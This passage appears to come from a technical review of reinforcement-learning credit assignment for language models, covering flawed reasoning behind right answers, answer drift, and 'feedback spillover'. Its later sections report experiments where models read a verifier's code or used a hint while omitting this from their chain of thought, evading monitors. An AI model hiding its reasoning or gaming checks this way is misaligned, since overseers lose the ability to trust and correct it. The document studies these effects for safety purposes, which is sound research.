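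On five kinds of task with a real robot arm, such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, the full method raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Training with the generated episodes accounted for 11.6 of these points. The ablations vary the amount of generated data and leave out the real successes, so they don't show how much the strict threshold contributed.

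### From text to physical tasks

The mathematics of uniform credit is the same for tool calls and arm movements, but some remedies are harder to apply to robots. GiGPO's gains come from simulations in which a program can recognise a repeated state exactly. Two camera images of the same table are almost never identical, so a robot would need approximate matching. Feng and colleagues suggest using embeddings, but these can miss small differences that determine whether an action works, as they did with instructions. Pairing is also limited on real robots, because nobody can make an object slip in the same way across eight attempts.

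The danger of false positives generalizes better, since Egashira and colleagues found it in arithmetic and Huang and colleagues in navigation. But missed rewards may be a bigger problem on real robots than in these experiments, because each real success is expensive and developers can't always replace it with a generated one.

Sakib also used far more episodes, 19,200 in each training run, while Guo and colleagues collected 50 real episodes per kind of task in each of two rounds. With so few episodes, unfair credit for individual actions is unlikely to average out, and a handful of wrong verdicts can make up a large share of the training data.

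## Observed side effects: what else a whole-response score reinforces

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a policy's answers or actions improved. A whole-response score also trains the reasoning that led to them. Even as the success rate rises, that reasoning can still contain mistakes, continue after the problem is solved, or leave out things a human reader would want to know.

### Right answers with wrong steps

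In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured the trace error rate of policies on school-level math problems. This is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They estimated it by having people check 200 right-answer solutions from each model.

One policy started from a 70-billion-parameter model that had been shown only five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, learned to imitate those with the right answer, and repeated the process. Unlike GRPO, this method never penalizes wrong responses, but it reinforces every token of an accepted solution equally. A second policy imitated human-written solutions, and a third did the same before training on its own right answers.

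| Training | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions, then own right-answer solutions | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |

The low end of each range counts only mistakes that both checkers marked, and the high end counts those that at least one marked. In one flawed solution, the policy correctly calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right total for two days.

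The gap between 19.8% and 11.4% doesn't prove that outcome training damaged the reasoning, because the other policy had better examples to imitate. The last two rows are a fairer before-and-after comparison, and the 0.7-point increase there was not statistically significant.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, and trained the policy to imitate the solution with the highest predicted score. When the reward model also chose among the finished solutions at test time, trace error was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the policy trained on exact answer checks. Both policies learned from one score per solution, so changing the evaluator more than halved trace error without assigning credit to individual steps. The reward model seems to have learned to check steps, since its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the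 time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

More recent models still make such mistakes. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking mode off. In solutions with the right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, while 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right in solutions with the wrong answer. These percentages don't measure how often a whole-response score pushes a step in the wrong direction, because a step's correctness differs from its advantage.

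*FAPO* (2025) tracked "flawed positives", right answers reached through flawed reasoning. During training, they stayed at about 30% of right answers while accuracy rose. At that share, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% would increase flawed positives from 12% to 18% of all responses. The paper also simulated training by treating the policy's accuracy on each problem as its stage of learning. In the simulation, flawed positives made up a smaller share of right answers as accuracy rose. Both results can be right, because the simulation compares hard problems with easy ones, where a policy makes fewer mistakes anyway.

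In *FAPO*, penalising flawed positives improved results, though slowly at first. The paper suggests that flawed solutions are useful early on, when the policy can't yet produce sound ones. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), training with rubrics that assess the reasoning reduced "miracle steps", jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation, from 175 to 50. Cases of neglected conditions fell from 232 to 113, but cases of irrelevant material rose from 67 to 118.

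Perfect token-level credit would solve only part of this problem. The remark about two days in a day probably had no effect on the answer, so its exact advantage would be about zero and training would neither reinforce nor discourage it. But a miracle step raises the chance of a right answer, so its exact advantage is positive and perfect credit would reinforce it more reliably than a uniform score does. To discourage such steps, the evaluator has to check the reasoning.

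### Reasoning that continues past the right answer

A response can also reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one, which *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls answer drift. The paper's method, DASH, searches the response for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is", and compares each answer with the stored correct answer, so it needs no step labels or additional model.

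These answers divide the response into segments. DASH reinforces segments that end in a right answer and discourages those that end in a wrong one, even if this reverses the sign of the response's advantage. It reinforces each repeated confirmation of a right answer less than the one before. Within a segment that ends in a wrong answer, the penalty grows to as much as three times its initial size. DASH also changes the whole-response score by giving drift responses partial credit, which is larger when less text follows the drift.

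Suppose a response finds the right answer after 3,000 tokens, confirms it at token 4,000 and ends with a wrong answer at token 10,000. If its advantage is −0.6, the settings used with GRPO give:

| Segment | GRPO, per token | DASH, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right answer | −0.6 | +0.06 |
| Confirming it | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Moving to the wrong answer | −0.6 | −0.6, growing to −1.8 |

DASH penalizes the harmful segment most, as intended. But in a drift response, the formulas treat everything before the first answer as nearly neutral, so the confirmation gets ten times as much credit per token as the reasoning that found the answer.

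Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 16,500 mathematics problems, adding DASH to both GRPO and Dr. GRPO:

| Method | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.48 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
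| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 points with GRPO and 1.3 with Dr. GRPO. According to the paper's conclusion, DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but plain Dr. GRPO scored 2.8 points higher there. With GRPO, DASH also gained 1.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 on a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO changed response length by only 0.03%, perhaps because this version switches off the growing penalty. But the responses contained 41% fewer phrases that abandon an approach and 14% less hedging. Phrases that point out a contradiction became 13% more common, which Lee and colleagues interpret as useful self-checking. On AIME 2025, however, these phrases increased while accuracy fell.

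The ablation weakens the case for segment credit. Without partial credit for drift responses, the GRPO version averaged 54.6, below both plain GRPO and the untrained model. Most of the benefit therefore depended on a change to the whole-response score. Lee and colleagues didn't test partial credit with uniform advantages, which might have worked just as well.

Exact token-level credit would penalize drift, since moving from a right answer to a wrong one greatly lowers the chance of success. It wouldn't stop harmless repetition, because confirming an answer for the fifth time has an advantage of about zero if the checker ignores length. Developers who want shorter responses therefore have to include length in the score.

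### Penalties on the output that change the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their output, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises the chain of thought directly, the policy may learn to misbehave without mentioning it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) show in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalising only the output, a proposed safeguard, can still change the reasoning. They call this effect feedback spillover.

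The policy gradient shows how this happens. Call the reasoning z and the output y. If the output incurs a penalty P, and we leave out the baseline, the penalty contributes

−P × ∇ log π(z | x) − P × ∇ log π(y | x, z)

to the update. The term containing π(z | x) trains the reasoning. If a policy that mentions cheating in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in its output, this term makes such reasoning less likely. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. The other term trains only the output tokens, but the same parameters also produce the reasoning, so a habit of omitting something from the output can generalise to the reasoning. This is parametric spillover.

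Each mechanism has a proposed remedy. Reward targeting applies the penalty only to output tokens, while the task reward still trains the whole response. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so the output model can learn to omit something without changing the parameters that produce the reasoning.

Drori and colleagues tested these ideas in three settings. In each, they also applied the penalty's check to the reasoning, but never used its output there for training. They averaged the results over ten runs.

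| Task | What the penalty targets in the output | Effect on the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model submits an answer to a program that contains the right one | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the program's code | Mentions became less frequent, although nearly all answers were right | No spillover, high reward |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factors the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
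| A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers questions with the help of a hint | Mentioning the hint | Mentions became much less frequent, although the model still used the hint | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, but reward close to zero |

In the program and hint tasks, the researchers randomised the right answers, so the policy could succeed reliably only by reading the program or using the hint. When it succeeded without mentioning that it had done so, its written reasoning left out how it had found the answer.

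In the polynomial task, by contrast, the missing text may mean that the policy had changed its method, since it could factor the derivative without expanding it. One of the researchers agreed, in a reply to a reader, that this task shows a large change in reasoning but isn't an example of obfuscation.

The hint task also limits what we can conclude about the remedies. Each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but somewhat reduced reward, and combining them made training fail almost completely. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the remedies improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. The researchers' summary of the results is more cautious, reporting comparable or better task performance in two of the three settings.

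### Why exact credit would not stop spillover

In conditional spillover, a penalty on the output also trains the reasoning, because the reasoning affects the output. This happens even without credit diffusion. Suppose half of the policy's chains of thought mention reading the program's code, and the output mentions it 60% of the time when the reasoning does and 10% of the time otherwise. If each output that mentions the code receives a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.35. Mentioning the code in the reasoning then has an exact advantage of −0.25, and leaving it out has one of +0.25.

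Perfect token-level credit would therefore still suppress the mention, and with less noise. Reward targeting prevents this by deliberately ignoring a real effect of the reasoning on the score. Parametric spillover would also remain under perfect token-level credit, because it comes from shared parameters and can occur even when only output tokens receive the penalty.

The random updates from credit diffusion average out over many responses, but both kinds of spillover can push the reasoning in the same direction throughout training.

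### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence. One guideline, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

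OpenAI hasn't always followed this practice. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

A grader that can't see the reasoning can't score it directly, but if training applies the grader's score to the whole response, the score still changes the probability of every reasoning token. Drori and colleagues used penalties that didn't depend on the reasoning, and spillover still occurred. OpenAI's guideline removes one source of pressure on the chain of thought but can't by itself guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Developers could apply such penalties only to output tokens, though this leaves parametric spillover and may reduce task performance.

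These experiments used small models and tasks built to reveal the effect, so they don't show how strong spillover is in OpenAI's systems. Drori and colleagues also note that the policies left out only reasoning they didn't need to write down to complete the task. Hiding reasoning may be harder when a policy has to work through the problem in writing.

That protection may weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. It also finds that lower prediction error in the base model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

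OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. These evaluations could detect spillover if they test the behaviours that the output graders penalise, in tasks where investigators can confirm the behaviour without relying on the chain of thought. Drori and colleagues ask developers who cite monitorability in a safety case to explain how they reduced spillover.
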